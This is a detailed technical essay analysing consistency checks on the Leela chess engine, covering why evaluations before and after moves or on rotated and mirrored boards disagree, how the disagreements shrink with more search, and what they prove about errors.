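Leela also tends to overestimate the moves it chooses, because a move can look best either because it is good or because Leela has misjudged it. Suppose two moves are both worth 0.20, and Leela's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25, independently of the other. The higher estimate is 0.25 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.225, and Leela overrates its chosen move by 0.025 on average even though neither estimate is biased. The error tends to grow with the number of plausible moves and the uncertainty about each. Further search of the chosen move then tends to lower its evaluation. Forced moves don't have this bias because Leela doesn't select them.

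The rates fit this account. Recommended moves failed about 3 times as often as forced ones at the lowest threshold, 6.5 times as often at 0.1 and 4 times as often at 0.25. But the last ratio is unstable. It was 10 in the June 2023 version of the paper, because only 0.02% of forced moves in that version had a gap above 0.25.

The control is also imperfect because the two samples contain different kinds of position. Few middlegame positions have only one legal move, so Fluri and colleagues presumably had to search far more than 400,000 positions to find enough. A single program in their code repository, *rl testing experiments*, runs both checks on either a list of positions or a database of games supplied by the user. The repository's instructions don't cover how Fluri and colleagues selected the positions with one legal move.

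Whatever the method, nearly all of these positions must involve a check, because with at least ten pieces on the board, a player who isn't in check will almost always have several legal moves. A check can mean that the game is already decided, in which case both evaluations will be close to 1 or -1 and can't differ much. It can also mean that the position is sharp and easy to misjudge. The forced-move rate could be lower or higher than for ordinary positions with the same kind of search. A closer comparison would use recommended moves from positions where the player is in check but has two or three legal moves.

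### The missing history

The network's input can also differ slightly in form after the move, because it includes the previous seven half-moves. *rl testing experiments* accepts lists of positions in FEN, a one-line notation that records where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and a few other facts, but no earlier positions. The repository's example configuration uses this format, though the repository also accepts a database of games, which would preserve the earlier moves.

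If the two checks used FEN, the network received the same position with different histories. In the first search, the position after the move has a known predecessor, the search's starting position, but in the second search it has none. The network's output can differ slightly between the two, and as with the colour grid on mirrored boards, a small difference may lead the search to explore different moves.

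*GTP Extensions*, part of the documentation for KataGo, an engine that plays Go with a neural network and tree search, warns that such engines may "mildly bias" their suggested moves according to the most recent ones. KataGo therefore has a command for setting up a position with no history. How much history affects Leela's evaluations in these checks is unknown. If the effect is as mild as in Go, it could contribute to gaps near 0.05 but would seldom explain one of 0.5 unless the search magnified it.

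History can also matter under the rules of chess, because a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. If a search starts with no history, it counts a return to the position before the move as the first occurrence, when it should be at least the second. This is especially likely with forced moves, since players who can't win often give repeated checks to repeat the position. With perfect play, the missing history rarely changes the result, because the players can repeat the moves once more. But a search with a small budget may not follow the repetition far enough to recognise the draw.

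### Rook to e8

One of the published failures is serious enough to lose a game. In a position from a master-level game, with Black to move, Leela recommends moving a rook to e8 (Re8) and gives Black a 68% chance of winning. When Fluri and colleagues play the move and have Leela evaluate the new position, its estimate falls to 0%, because Re8 allows White to force checkmate.

Black's q before the move was at least 0.36, since a 68% chance of winning leaves at most a 32% chance of losing. Fluri and colleagues note that Leela assigns a q of exactly 1 or -1 only when it has found a forced checkmate. If the second search found White's mate, Black's q fell to -1 and the gap was at least 1.36, which would make this one of the fewer than 40 positions among the 400,000 with a gap above 1.0.

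This contradiction shows which evaluation is wrong, unlike those between mirrored or rotated boards. A person can verify the checkmate by playing through the moves, so the 68% was the mistake. The example also matters more in practice than most of the others, because the error is in the rating of the move Leela would play. An engine that rates a position too highly may still choose the right move, but with a search limit of 400 nodes, Leela would have played this move and allowed the mate.

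The first search must have examined Re8 many times, since Leela recommended it. It either never tried White's winning reply or tried it too rarely to affect the average.

### Search traps

Computer scientists had studied this weakness before AlphaZero or Leela existed. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) proposed that Monte Carlo tree search had done well in Go but poorly in chess because chess contains many "search traps". A search trap is a position, reached by a player's legal move, in which the opponent has a short forced win. Its level is the length of that win in half-moves. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player makes any reply, and the opponent wins on the next move.

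To find out how common traps are, Ramanujan and colleagues examined positions from 200 grandmaster games after 15, 31, 47 and 63 half-moves. At 47 half-moves, the player could move into a trap of level 5 or less in roughly 12% of positions. They also generated 200 games by choosing a random move a third of the time and a chess program's move otherwise, and up to 15% of those positions contained traps. A game of Go can hardly end as abruptly as a chess game that falls to a trap, because the score in Go depends on territory across the whole board.

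A full search, which examines every move and reply to a fixed depth, always finds a trap if it goes one half-move deeper than the trap's level. Ramanujan and colleagues compared this search with UCT, a basic version of Monte Carlo tree search that has no neural network. They gave UCT as many nodes as the full search needed and recorded its estimates for the trap move and the move it rated best. The table gives the results for four positions.

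| Trap level | UCT's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.083 | -0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | -0.012 |
| 5 | -0.056 | -0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

The correct value of every trap move is -1 because it loses by force. UCT rated the level-1 trap below its best move, but it rated the level-5 and level-7 traps within 0.01 of that move, so it hardly distinguished them from playable moves. Each row describes a single position, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

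The explanation is again averaging, because the many harmless lines outweigh the one winning sequence. Ramanujan and colleagues also found that, in the position with a level-7 trap, nearly 95% of UCT's search went deeper than seven half-moves, and some of it went as deep as 20. The search followed longer lines that looked promising, although the winning line was short. A later survey, *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), also identifies averaging as the basic drawback of the standard method in games with many tactical traps. It describes hybrid programs that add a shallow full search to catch the traps.

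Leela plays chess much better than the programs in these experiments. Ramanujan and colleagues found in 2012 that even when UCT used a conventional program's evaluation of each position, 50,000 rounds of search made it only about as strong as a full search two half-moves deep. Leela plays at a superhuman level with 400 nodes because its network detects most threats without searching. UCT's error rate is therefore a poor guide to Leela's, but Leela averages values in the same way and can fail for the same reason.

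Leela's search may never visit a refutation if the policy gives that reply a very low prior. UCT would visit it at least once, because it tries every legal reply before repeating any.

The selection rule gives a sense of how long this can last. Suppose White has a winning reply to Black's last move, but the policy gives it a prior of 0.001. White's main alternative has a prior of 0.6, takes three-quarters of the visits and has a q of -0.30 from White's side. Let c be 2, and let the winning reply start at -0.60, which is the value of the position (also about -0.30) less a penalty of 0.30 for moves not yet tried. After 200 visits to the position, the scores are

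main reply: -0.30 + 2 × 0.6 × √200 / 151 = -0.19

winning reply: -0.60 + 2 × 0.001 × √200 / 1 = -0.57.

The search keeps choosing the main reply. If the main reply's q stays at -0.30, the winning reply overtakes it only after about 24,000 visits to this position, 60 times the experiment's entire budget. If the winning reply had a prior of 0.01, it would overtake after about 350 visits. So whether Leela finds a refutation at this budget can depend on whether its policy gives the move a low prior or an extremely low one.

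Something like this may have happened with Re8, though the published example doesn't include White's priors. The second search started after the move, so its whole budget went to White's replies, which may have been enough to reach the mate. The network may also have rated White's replies differently without the preceding moves in its input.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, observed a related weakness in Leela, which did worse than Stockfish on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed problem from the late 1970s. Such problems are designed to be hard to solve, so this result is only weak evidence about ordinary games. The Re8 position is more troubling because it arose in an actual game between two people.

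Ramanujan and colleagues define a "soft trap" as a move that lets the opponent force a substantial advantage, as measured by some evaluation function, though not necessarily checkmate. In one of their positions, Black is in check and a search two half-moves deep recommends moving the king to h8. White then pushes a pawn to f5, trapping Black's rook, and Black must at least give up a queen and a rook for White's queen. A search eight half-moves deep avoids this by moving a pawn to g6. In 52% of the 50 complete grandmaster games they examined, there was at least one position where the deep and shallow searches disagreed significantly about the best move's value.

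Soft traps are a plausible source of the moderate gaps in the recommended-move check. If Leela overlooks a reply that wins a piece, its evaluation might fall by 0.3 when the second search finds the reply, whereas an overlooked mate could lower it by more than 1. About 800 recommended moves had a gap above 0.25, and fewer than 40 had a gap above 1.0. One would expect this proportion if Leela overlooks the loss of a piece far more often than a mate, although averaging and Leela's tendency to choose moves it overrates also contribute to these gaps.

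### Only one step of the line

After a search, Leela can list the whole line it predicts, made up of the moves it rates best for each side. Under perfect play, the value should stay the same along the line, apart from the change of sign at each turn. The recommended-move check tests this only for the first move.

A test of single steps can therefore miss slow changes. Suppose Leela's evaluation, always converted to White's side, rises by 0.04 with each half-move. No step exceeds the 0.05 threshold, so the test reports nothing, but after ten half-moves the evaluation has risen by 0.4. If White was the better side from the start, the first evaluation was much too cautious. By contrast, the back-and-forth that averaging produces favours whichever player is to move, so it largely cancels over two half-moves instead of accumulating.

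A trap can also be too deep for playing one move to expose it. In one version of their experiment, Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT's search from the trap itself, which corresponds to the second evaluation in the recommended-move check. In the level-3 trap, UCT soon found the win and its estimate fell to -1. In the level-5 and level-7 traps, the estimate generally stayed above -0.15, even with ten times as many nodes as a full search needed, although UCT solved the level-7 trap in some runs. A before-and-after comparison would have exposed the level-3 trap, because the value was close to zero before the move and -1 after it. It would usually have missed the deeper traps, because both evaluations would have been wrong by about the same amount.

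For Leela, the depth at which this happens is unknown and surely greater. The check can catch a blunder only if the second search finds a refutation that the first missed, as it did with Re8. If White's mate had been a few moves longer, Leela might have evaluated both positions as good for Black and passed the check. Following the recommended line for ten half-moves could reveal deeper traps, but it would take eleven searches per position instead of two.

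## How violation rates fall as Leela searches more

All the rates so far come from searches of 400 nodes. If Leela contradicts itself because its searches stop too early, searching more nodes should remove many of the contradictions. Fluri and colleagues tested this by running the recommended-move check at seven node limits, from 1 to 3,200.

With a budget of one node, the search ends after the network evaluates the current position and before it visits any move, so the evaluation is in effect the network's own output. The same is true of the position after the recommended move, so the check compares two raw network outputs. They differed by more than 0.05 for 53.9% of recommended moves. The rate fell to 19.5% at 400 nodes and 6.5% at 3,200.

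The June 2023 version of the paper shows the falling rates at intermediate node counts, up to 1,600. Its figures are close to the October version's at 400 nodes but lower at 1 node (46.3% against 53.9%), so the two sets shouldn't be mixed.

| Nodes (June version) | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 23.6% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 32.4% | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 200 | 27.5% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
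| 400 | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 800 | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.08% | < 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 10.3% | 0.9% | 0.05% | < 0.01% |

The first 100 nodes of search removed most of the large contradictions but left most of the small ones. Gaps above 0.5 became about 13 times rarer, while gaps above 0.05 fell by less than a third. We would expect this pattern if many of the network's worst errors are simple tactical oversights, which even a small search can correct.

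### The slope of the line

Fluri and colleagues plotted the number of violations against the number of nodes, with both on logarithmic scales. At the larger budgets the points lie almost on a straight line, whichever threshold is used. A straight line on such a plot means that the rate follows a power law,

rate = A / Nᵏ,

where N is the number of nodes, A is a constant and k is the steepness of the line. With k = 1, doubling the search would halve the violations. With k = 0.5, it would take four times the search to halve them.

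Two points are enough to calculate k. At the lowest threshold, the October figures for 400 and 3,200 nodes give

k = log(19.5 / 6.5) / log(3,200 / 400) = log 3 / log 8 = 0.53.

The next table does the same for the other thresholds. Its last column gives 10^(1/k), the factor by which the budget would have to grow for violations to become ten times rarer.

| Gap | 400 nodes | 3,200 nodes | k | Fall per doubling | Extra search for a tenfold drop |
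|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| > 0.05 | 19.5% | 6.5% | 0.53 | 31% | 78 times |
| > 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.79 | 42% | 18 times |
| > 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.91 | 47% | 12 times |

The bottom row is rough because the published percentages are rounded. A published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and 0.03% could be 0.025% to 0.035%. Within those limits, k could be between 0.70 and 1.11, and a tenfold drop in the violation rate could take 8 to 27 times as much search.

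All three tenfold drops also lie outside the range that Fluri and colleagues tested, which ended at 3,200 nodes. Starting from 400 nodes, a tenfold drop would take about 5,000 nodes for gaps above 0.25, 7,300 for gaps above 0.1 and 31,000 for gaps above 0.05. The first two figures are not far beyond the tested range, but the third is almost ten times its upper limit, and the trend may change before then.

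The curve does bend at small budgets. Between 1 and 400 nodes, the October figures at the lowest threshold give a k of 0.17, a third of the value for larger budgets. Some bend is unavoidable, because a rate can't keep rising past 100% as the budget shrinks. But k therefore depends on the range we measure it over, and a k measured between 400 and 3,200 nodes may not hold at 30,000.

Fluri and colleagues conclude that more search improves consistency "but slowly", because searching eight times as many nodes reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. "Slowly" describes the small gaps better than the large ones. Violations with gaps above 0.25, which are better evidence of real misjudgements, fell almost in proportion to the extra search.

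### How much the gaps themselves shrink

A violation rate can fall a long way even if the gaps hardly change, because many of them lie just above the threshold. The figures for 400 nodes allow a rough estimate of how much the gaps shrank. (This calculation and the next are not in the paper.)

At 400 nodes, 19.5% of pairs had a gap above 0.05 and 2.6% had a gap above 0.1. At 3,200 nodes, 6.5% had a gap above 0.05. Searching eight times as many nodes therefore cut the violation rate at the 0.05 threshold by two-thirds, but the gap that 6.5% of pairs exceeded shrank by only about a third, from about 0.073 to 0.05. The 0.073 figure is interpolated on logarithmic scales from the two rates at 400 nodes. The same method at the 0.1 threshold gives a reduction of nearly half, from about 0.18 to 0.1.

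We can compare this with the gap that arises because Leela averages over the opponent's replies before the move but not after it. Suppose an inferior reply has a prior p and a q that is Δ below that of the best reply. The search keeps returning to it only as long as the exploration term makes up the difference. After N visits to the position, the number of visits n to the inferior reply is therefore given roughly by

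c × p × √N / n = Δ.

The reply's effect on the average is its share of the visits times its shortfall:

(n / N) × Δ = c × p / √N.

How much worse a reply is doesn't affect the gap, because the search visits worse replies proportionally less often. If c is 2 and the inferior replies have a combined prior of 0.5, averaging produces a gap of 0.05 after 400 visits and 0.018 after 3,200. Eight times as many visits should shrink this kind of gap by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

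The estimated reduction at the lowest threshold was only about 1.5. So averaging may explain many of the small gaps at 400 nodes, but probably fewer of those that remain at 3,200. Some of the rest may come from causes that extra search barely affects, such as differences in the history the network receives before and after the move. The estimate is crude because it treats c and the values of the replies as fixed while the search grows.

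### Rotated boards improve more slowly

Only one other check, which compares random boards with their rotations and reflections, has results at more than one search budget. Fluri and colleagues ran it on 200,000 boards with 400 nodes and on 50,000 boards with 1,600 nodes. The recommended-move figures below come from the June version.

| Check | Gap | 400 nodes | 1,600 nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
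| Board transformations | > 0.05 | 20.2% | 15.0% | 1.3 times |
| Recommended move | > 0.05 | 19.6% | 10.3% | 1.9 times |
| Board transformations | > 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.5 times |
| Recommended move | > 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2 times |

At the lowest threshold, the recommended-move and random-board checks failed about equally often at 400 nodes, but at 1,600 nodes the recommended-move check failed much less often. The comparison at 0.25 is weaker because the recommended-move rates are so small that rounding alone could put the reduction anywhere between a factor of about 1 and a factor of about 3. The October figures for 400 and 3,200 nodes suggest a reduction by a factor of about 3.5 for the same fourfold increase in search.

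For rotated boards, k at the lowest threshold is only about 0.21. If k stayed the same at larger budgets, halving the violations would take about 25 times as much search, compared with just under 4 times for recommended moves. Two budgets can't show whether the points lie on a line, so this is only an indication of how slow the improvement was.

One possible explanation is that, in the recommended-move check, both searches examine many of the same positions in the same orientation. If the network overrates a certain kind of position for White, it does so in both searches, and the error largely cancels when we compare the evaluations. Much of the remaining discrepancy comes from differences in which positions the two searches examined, and these differences tend to disappear as the searches grow.

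Rotating the board also rotates every position in the search tree. If the network overrates a piece on one side of the board, the error can affect thousands of positions in the original tree and none of their counterparts in the rotated one, or the reverse. Averaging more evaluations won't remove an error that most of them share. Extra search would help mainly by reaching captures, checkmates or other events that make the correct evaluation clear.

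Fluri and colleagues didn't vary the number of nodes searched for forced moves or mirrored positions. Consistency on forced moves would probably improve much as it does on recommended moves, since both checks compare evaluations before and after a move. The effect on mirrored positions is harder to guess, because nearly all pairs already agree closely at 400 nodes.

### Were the tested settings superhuman?

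The experiments were meant to find errors in a player that no human can correct, so Leela's contradictions at 400 nodes would be less interesting if it were weaker than the best humans at that setting.

These budgets are small compared with ordinary engine use. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) measured about 20,000 rounds of search per second for Leela with a large convolutional network on modern graphics cards. At that speed, 400 nodes take 0.02 seconds and 3,200 take about 0.16 seconds. Fluri and colleagues' searches were slower because they evaluated one position at a time.

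A chess player who read the researchers' online summary of the paper objected that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman with so few nodes, perhaps not even with 1,600, and that the budgets put it somewhere between a strong amateur and a grandmaster. The player had also rerun some of the published examples on a home computer with a similar version of Leela. In a mirrored pair for which the paper reported very different evaluations, Leela found the winning rook move on both boards after roughly 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The player asked why the researchers had spent days of computing time on the experiments but not a few seconds on each position.

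The recommended-move check needs two searches for each of 400,000 positions. At three seconds per search, that would take about 28 days on one graphics card, and this is only one of four checks.

The authors replied that the settings were superhuman, citing estimates of about 3000 Elo for a 2021 version of Leela at 100 nodes and 3300 at 1,000. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76%. No human has reached 2900 on the international chess federation's rating list. The authors added that Leela contributors thought recent versions were likely to be superhuman with as few as 20 nodes.

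After a private exchange with one of the authors, the player partly withdrew the objection, accepting that Leela is almost certainly superhuman when it searches from hundreds of nodes up to 1,600, though probably not when it searches only 1.

The estimates come from *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (Meloni, 2021). Meloni ran more than 110,000 games between engines with fixed numbers of nodes. To relate the results to human ratings, Meloni used an old engine called Fruit, which was rated 2830 on a list calibrated with hundreds of games between computers and people. Meloni gave Fruit less time because the modern computer was faster, matched it against Stockfish, and built the rest of the scale from further games. Leela was rated above 2200 with 1 node and around 3000 with 100.

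Interpolating between 100 and 1,000 nodes gives a rating of about 3180 at the default budget of 400 nodes. Against a player rated 2850, that would mean an expected score of about 87%. Leela would still be stronger than that player even if the estimate were too high by a fairly large amount. The estimate is uncertain because the scale rests on a single engine's results against humans from about twenty years earlier and extends far above the ratings of anyone who took part. Games between engines may also exaggerate or understate the differences that games against humans would show.

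At 1 node, Leela is rated 2200, roughly as strong as a human master, so the 53.9% violation rate is evidence about the network, not about a superhuman player. On the available estimates, Leela is superhuman from 100 nodes upwards, so this limitation doesn't apply to those results.

Still, the rerun suggests that someone who lets Leela search for a few seconds will see fewer contradictions than the published rates imply. If the trends measured between 400 and 3,200 nodes continued to 12,000, about 3% of recommended moves would have a gap above 0.05 and about 0.01% would have one above 0.25. The second rate would still mean around 40 large contradictions in 400,000 positions, although that figure depends on the extrapolation and the rounding.

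The player may also have used a different network, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in the rerun came from extra search. In one of the examples without pawns, the player's copy of Leela found the right move with at most 125 nodes, fewer than the authors had used. The authors said that particular contradictions don't necessarily carry over between versions, but that some preliminary exploration suggested the overall results would be similar.

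### Newer evidence on strength with little search

Other researchers have since measured Leela's strength with little or no search. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used a small Leela network with 1,500 nodes. It scored 59% against Stockfish 13 with 60,000 nodes, and from this they estimated its rating at about 3050. They used Meloni's ratings for Stockfish, so this isn't an independent check of the human scale. The network Fluri and colleagues tested was much larger, with 15 blocks of 512 filters rather than 10 blocks of 128, and so had about 24 times as many weights in its main layers. It would very likely need far fewer than 1,500 nodes to reach the same strength.

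Leela's newer networks are very strong even without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report that one of them, playing the move its policy favours, is rated above 2600 on the website Lichess. Lichess ratings aren't equivalent to the international federation's, so this doesn't place it above the best grandmasters. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a match in which the network BT4, also using only its policy, won all five games against a human rated above 2100. A grandmaster would expect to do nearly as well against such an opponent, so the match shows little about how BT4 compares with the top players.

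Leela's ratings at normal speeds are much higher, but they come from far larger searches. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes an April 2026 computer rating list that puts Leela at 3444 and Stockfish at 3652. In tests that Pohl last updated that month, one version of Leela with a BT4 network scored 48.4% in 1,000 games against Stockfish 15.1. Neither result measures how Leela plays with 400 nodes.

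Leela's developers rely on small searches. According to Monroe and colleagues, a training run in April 2024 generated its games with 600 nodes per move. Later networks learned from these games, so the developers considered play at this search size good enough for training.

### Leela's later networks

In the convolutional design that Fluri and colleagues tested, information moves only from a square to its neighbours at each step. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out that information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1. The developers blamed this for Leela's trouble with ideas that involve distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another. In a transformer, every square can draw on every other square in a single step.

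Switching from convolutional networks to transformers made Leela's network much stronger. BT4, a transformer completed in February 2024, was 270 Elo above the best convolutional network when both played without search, even though it had slightly fewer weights and needed less computation. Monroe and colleagues found a similar difference, rating a transformer of the same size at 2374 and a convolutional network at 2096. The transformer's policy solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles, and the convolutional network's solved 82.1%.

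Much of the gain remains when Leela searches. Monroe and colleagues played 2,000 games between the two networks at each of three speeds, and the transformer was 105 to 112 Elo stronger. At the fastest speed, the convolutional version had about 160,000 rounds of search per game. If it played 80 moves, that would be about 2,000 per move, which is within the range Fluri and colleagues tested. Versions of Leela with these networks also beat Stockfish to win three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading computer competition.

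No published study appears to have repeated the consistency checks on any of these networks. *Chessformer* reports playing strength, puzzle scores and predictions of human moves, but no comparisons of equivalent positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares evaluations of reflected boards, but for language models rather than Leela.

A better network would probably reduce the violations that come from missed tactics, because its policy should give refutations higher priors. The higher puzzle scores suggest this, since most chess puzzles depend on finding a short tactical sequence. Violations would fall most in the recommended-move check, especially at the higher thresholds.

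There is less reason to expect much improvement on rotated boards. The transformers have separate learned parameters for individual squares and for pairs of squares, which let them learn how each piece moves but don't make them treat all orientations alike. The developers describe one shortcut that results. Part of BT4 seems to work out which enemy pieces can reach a given square, but in one position it wrongly linked a knight on d4 to f6, which is a bishop's move away. The developers suspect that it looks for a square a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away and a type of piece that can reach the target, without always checking that the piece moves in that way. If the network learned such shortcuts from ordinary games, they may work better in one orientation than in another.

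Mirrored positions could still produce contradictions. The strongest transformer that Monroe and colleagues trained receives the board from the side of the player to move, but its input also indicates whether that player is Black. They included this and other extra information mainly to keep the network compatible with Leela's software, and it had no noticeable effect on the network's strength in early experiments. But the colour information may slightly affect individual evaluations, as the colour grid seems to have done in the older network.

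Networks with the same design may also have different violation rates if they were trained differently. When Lc0 (2024) tested its networks on difficult puzzles without search, the policy from T80, the training run that produced the network checked for violations, did considerably better than that of an earlier network with the same architecture. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could use Fluri and colleagues' positions and code to run the checks on BT4 at the same search budgets.

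## How large the contradictions are, what they prove and how worse ones were found

### What a gap means in a game

On Leela's scale, a win is 1, a draw is 0 and a loss is -1, so a gap of 1.0 is the difference between a win and a draw, or between a draw and a loss. The largest possible gap is 2, which would require Leela to evaluate one board as a certain win and the other as a certain loss.

Smaller gaps are easier to picture as points in a long match. A win scores 1 point and a draw half a point, so a player whose evaluation is q can expect (q + 1) / 2 points per game. A gap of 0.05 comes to 2.5 points in 100 games. We can also turn these scores into rating differences. If a player expects a share s of the points, the Elo formula puts the player's advantage at

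400 × log₁₀(s / (1 - s)).

The table starts from an even game, where q is 0, and shows how much stronger than the opponent a player would have to be for q to rise by the size of the gap. (These conversions aren't in the paper.)

| Gap in q | Points in 100 games | Equivalent rating advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 191 |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 338 |
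| 1.0 | 50 | none is large enough |

Someone using Leela to analyse a game could ignore a gap of 0.05. A gap of 0.5 is like learning that an apparently equal opponent is nearly 200 rating points weaker. A gap of 1.0 has no rating equivalent, because no rating advantage makes a win certain.

### How many large gaps there were

The next table converts the rates at 400 nodes into numbers of positions.

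| Check | Positions | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | about 180 | about 40 | fewer than 20 |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | about 120 | about 40 | fewer than 40 |
| Forced move | 400,000 | about 40 | fewer than 40 | fewer than 40 |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | fewer than 40 | fewer than 40 | 0 |

The smallest counts are rough because the published percentages are rounded. A rate of 0.01% in 400,000 positions could mean 20 to 60 positions, whereas 0.09% of 200,000 boards is between 170 and 190. In total, somewhat more than 340 of the 1.4 million comparisons, or about one in 4,000, had a gap above 0.5.

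For recommended moves, the rate was about one in 3,300. If Leela played 25 middlegame moves per game with 400 nodes each, a gap of this size would occur in roughly one game in 130, and a gap above 0.25 in about one game in 20. These per-game estimates hold only if Leela's own games lead to positions like those in master games, which they may not.

### Why 69 points can be a gap of 0.7 or 1.4

The largest difference in win probability that Fluri and colleagues illustrate is 69 percentage points. The corresponding gap in q also depends on how much of that difference went to draws and how much to losses.

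Suppose Leela gives White a 0.70 chance of a win, 0.20 of a draw and 0.10 of a loss, so q is 0.60. On an equivalent board, it puts White's chance of a win at only 0.01. There are two simple ways this could happen:

- All the lost wins became draws. The chances are now 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10, so q is -0.09 and the gap is 0.69.
- All the lost wins became losses. The chances are now 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79, so q is -0.78 and the gap is 1.38.

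A 69-point fall in the chance of a win gives a gap of 0.69 plus any rise in the chance of a loss. If half of those wins became draws and half became losses, the gap would be about 1.04.

The chance of a loss can also fall. If the first evaluation is 0.69 for a win and 0.31 for a loss, and the second is a certain draw, q drops only from 0.38 to 0. If the first is 0.69 for a win and 0.31 for a draw, and the second is a certain loss, q drops from 0.69 to -1, a gap of 1.69. A 69-point drop in win probability can therefore produce any gap in q from 0.38 to 1.69.

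This matters for judging how typical an example is. On the random boards, a gap of 0.69 would be one of about 180, but a gap of 1.38 would be one of fewer than 20. The mistakes are also different. With a gap of 0.69, the evaluations differ mainly on whether White can convert an advantage, and with a gap of 1.38, on which side is winning.

### At least half the gap is error

The minimum error that a contradiction proves follows from a short argument. Let v be the true value that two boards share, and let q₁ and q₂ be Leela's evaluations of them. The distance between two numbers can't exceed the distance travelled by going through a third, so

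|q₁ - q₂| ≤ |q₁ - v| + |q₂ - v|.

The left side is the gap, g, and the right side is the sum of the two errors. If both errors were smaller than g/2, their sum would be smaller than g, which the inequality rules out. So at least one evaluation must be wrong by g/2 or more.

For a forced move, the same argument works once we reverse the sign of the second evaluation. For a recommended move, the expected result can legitimately change by some amount s, which lowers the bound to (g - s)/2. If the gap g is 0.5 and s is 0.011, one of the two evaluations is off by at least 0.24 instead of 0.25.

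The larger error can be as small as g/2 only if the true value lies exactly halfway between the evaluations. Under perfect play it often can't, because the true value must be -1, 0 or 1. If the evaluations are 0.20 and 0.80, for example, g/2 is 0.3, but an error that small would require a true value of 0.5. The second evaluation is off by 0.8 if the position is a draw, and the first is off by 0.8 if it is a win, so the larger error is at least 0.8.

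That stronger bound has limited use because it counts ordinary uncertainty as error. The half-gap bound holds even if we read Leela's evaluations as forecasts of games between fallible players, as long as the two boards should get the same forecast.

The published gaps for rotated boards can understate the disagreement, because Fluri and colleagues compared each of the seven transformed boards with the original but not with one another. Suppose Leela evaluates the original at 0.10, one rotation at 0.40 and another at -0.20. The recorded gap is 0.30, which proves an error of at least 0.15. But the two rotations differ by 0.60, so one of them must be off by at least 0.30. The spread of the eight evaluations can be up to twice the recorded gap.

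The bound also limits what we can conclude about how often Leela is wrong. On each of the 180 or so random boards with a gap above 0.5, at least one evaluation must have been off by more than 0.25. The check produced 1.6 million evaluations, eight for each board, so we can conclude only that at least one in about 9,000 had an error this serious.

### Which evaluation is wrong

When only two evaluations conflict, the numbers alone don't show which one is less accurate. With eight, the majority can still be wrong. If Leela evaluates seven of the boards near 0.10 and the eighth at 0.80, the eighth may be the most accurate, because a small search can overlook a winning combination in most orientations and find it in one. A vote works best when errors are independent, and eight searches guided by the same network are likely to share some of theirs.

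More search would often help decide the matter, and sometimes a person can settle it, as with the rook move to e8 that allowed a forced mate.

### Whether the move changes

A large gap doesn't prove that Leela would play a bad move. Suppose it rates its two best moves at 0.60 and 0.30 on one board, and the corresponding moves at 0.20 and -0.10 on the rotated board. The gap is 0.40, but Leela still picks the same move on both boards, because an error that affects all the moves equally doesn't change their order.

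Conversely, Leela may choose different moves even when the gap is zero, for example if two moves have values of 0.31 and 0.30 on one board and 0.30 and 0.31 on the other. Both choices may be good. In their online summary of the paper, the researchers said they compared evaluations instead of chosen moves because two engines with radically different evaluations can agree on a move, and a tiny change in evaluation can make one engine switch between equally good moves.

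Because of this choice, the gaps don't measure how often Leela's mistakes would lose it half a point or a full point. Measuring that requires knowing the true result of the position before and after each move.

Haque, Wei and Müller measured this directly for simple endings in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022). They used endgame tablebases, which are databases that give the result under perfect play of every position with a small number of pieces. A computer builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmates. With the tablebases, they could mark every move in the endings they studied as right or wrong. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a draw into a loss, or a win into a draw or a loss.

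Release 0.27 of Leela, with a strong network from an earlier training run, was tested on positions with three or four pieces in which the choice of move could change the result. With 400 rounds of search, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece endings. In the six kinds of four-piece ending, it made 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million positions, or one in 29,000. When it chose moves by the network's policy alone, without search, it made 47,581 mistakes, about 67 times as many.

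These endings are far simpler than a middlegame, so the mistake rate doesn't carry over to the positions that Fluri and colleagues used. But the study does count the moves that throw away a win or a draw, which a consistency check can't do.

### Errors that agree with each other

One position that Haque and colleagues examined also shows how a serious error could pass a consistency check. The player to move could win by moving the king to d3 or d5, but Leela preferred c3, which only draws. Its network rated the position after that move at 0.91 for the player who made it, when the correct value was 0. In a longer search, the drawing move kept the highest average for 6,000 rounds, and Leela switched to a winning move only after about 12,000.

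The mirroring check would probably miss the error in Leela's evaluation of the position after the move to c3. Leela's network receives almost the same input for this position and its mirror image, so it would probably rate both at around 0.91. The gap would be close to zero, although both evaluations would be off by about 0.91. No mirrored pair in Fluri and colleagues' sample had a gap above 1.0, so the half-gap bound can't prove an error greater than 0.5 for any of them.

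The checks are best at detecting errors that depend on something irrelevant, such as the orientation of the board. If an engine misjudges a whole type of ending, the error may affect every version of a position equally, so the engine's largest errors could be among the hardest for these checks to find.

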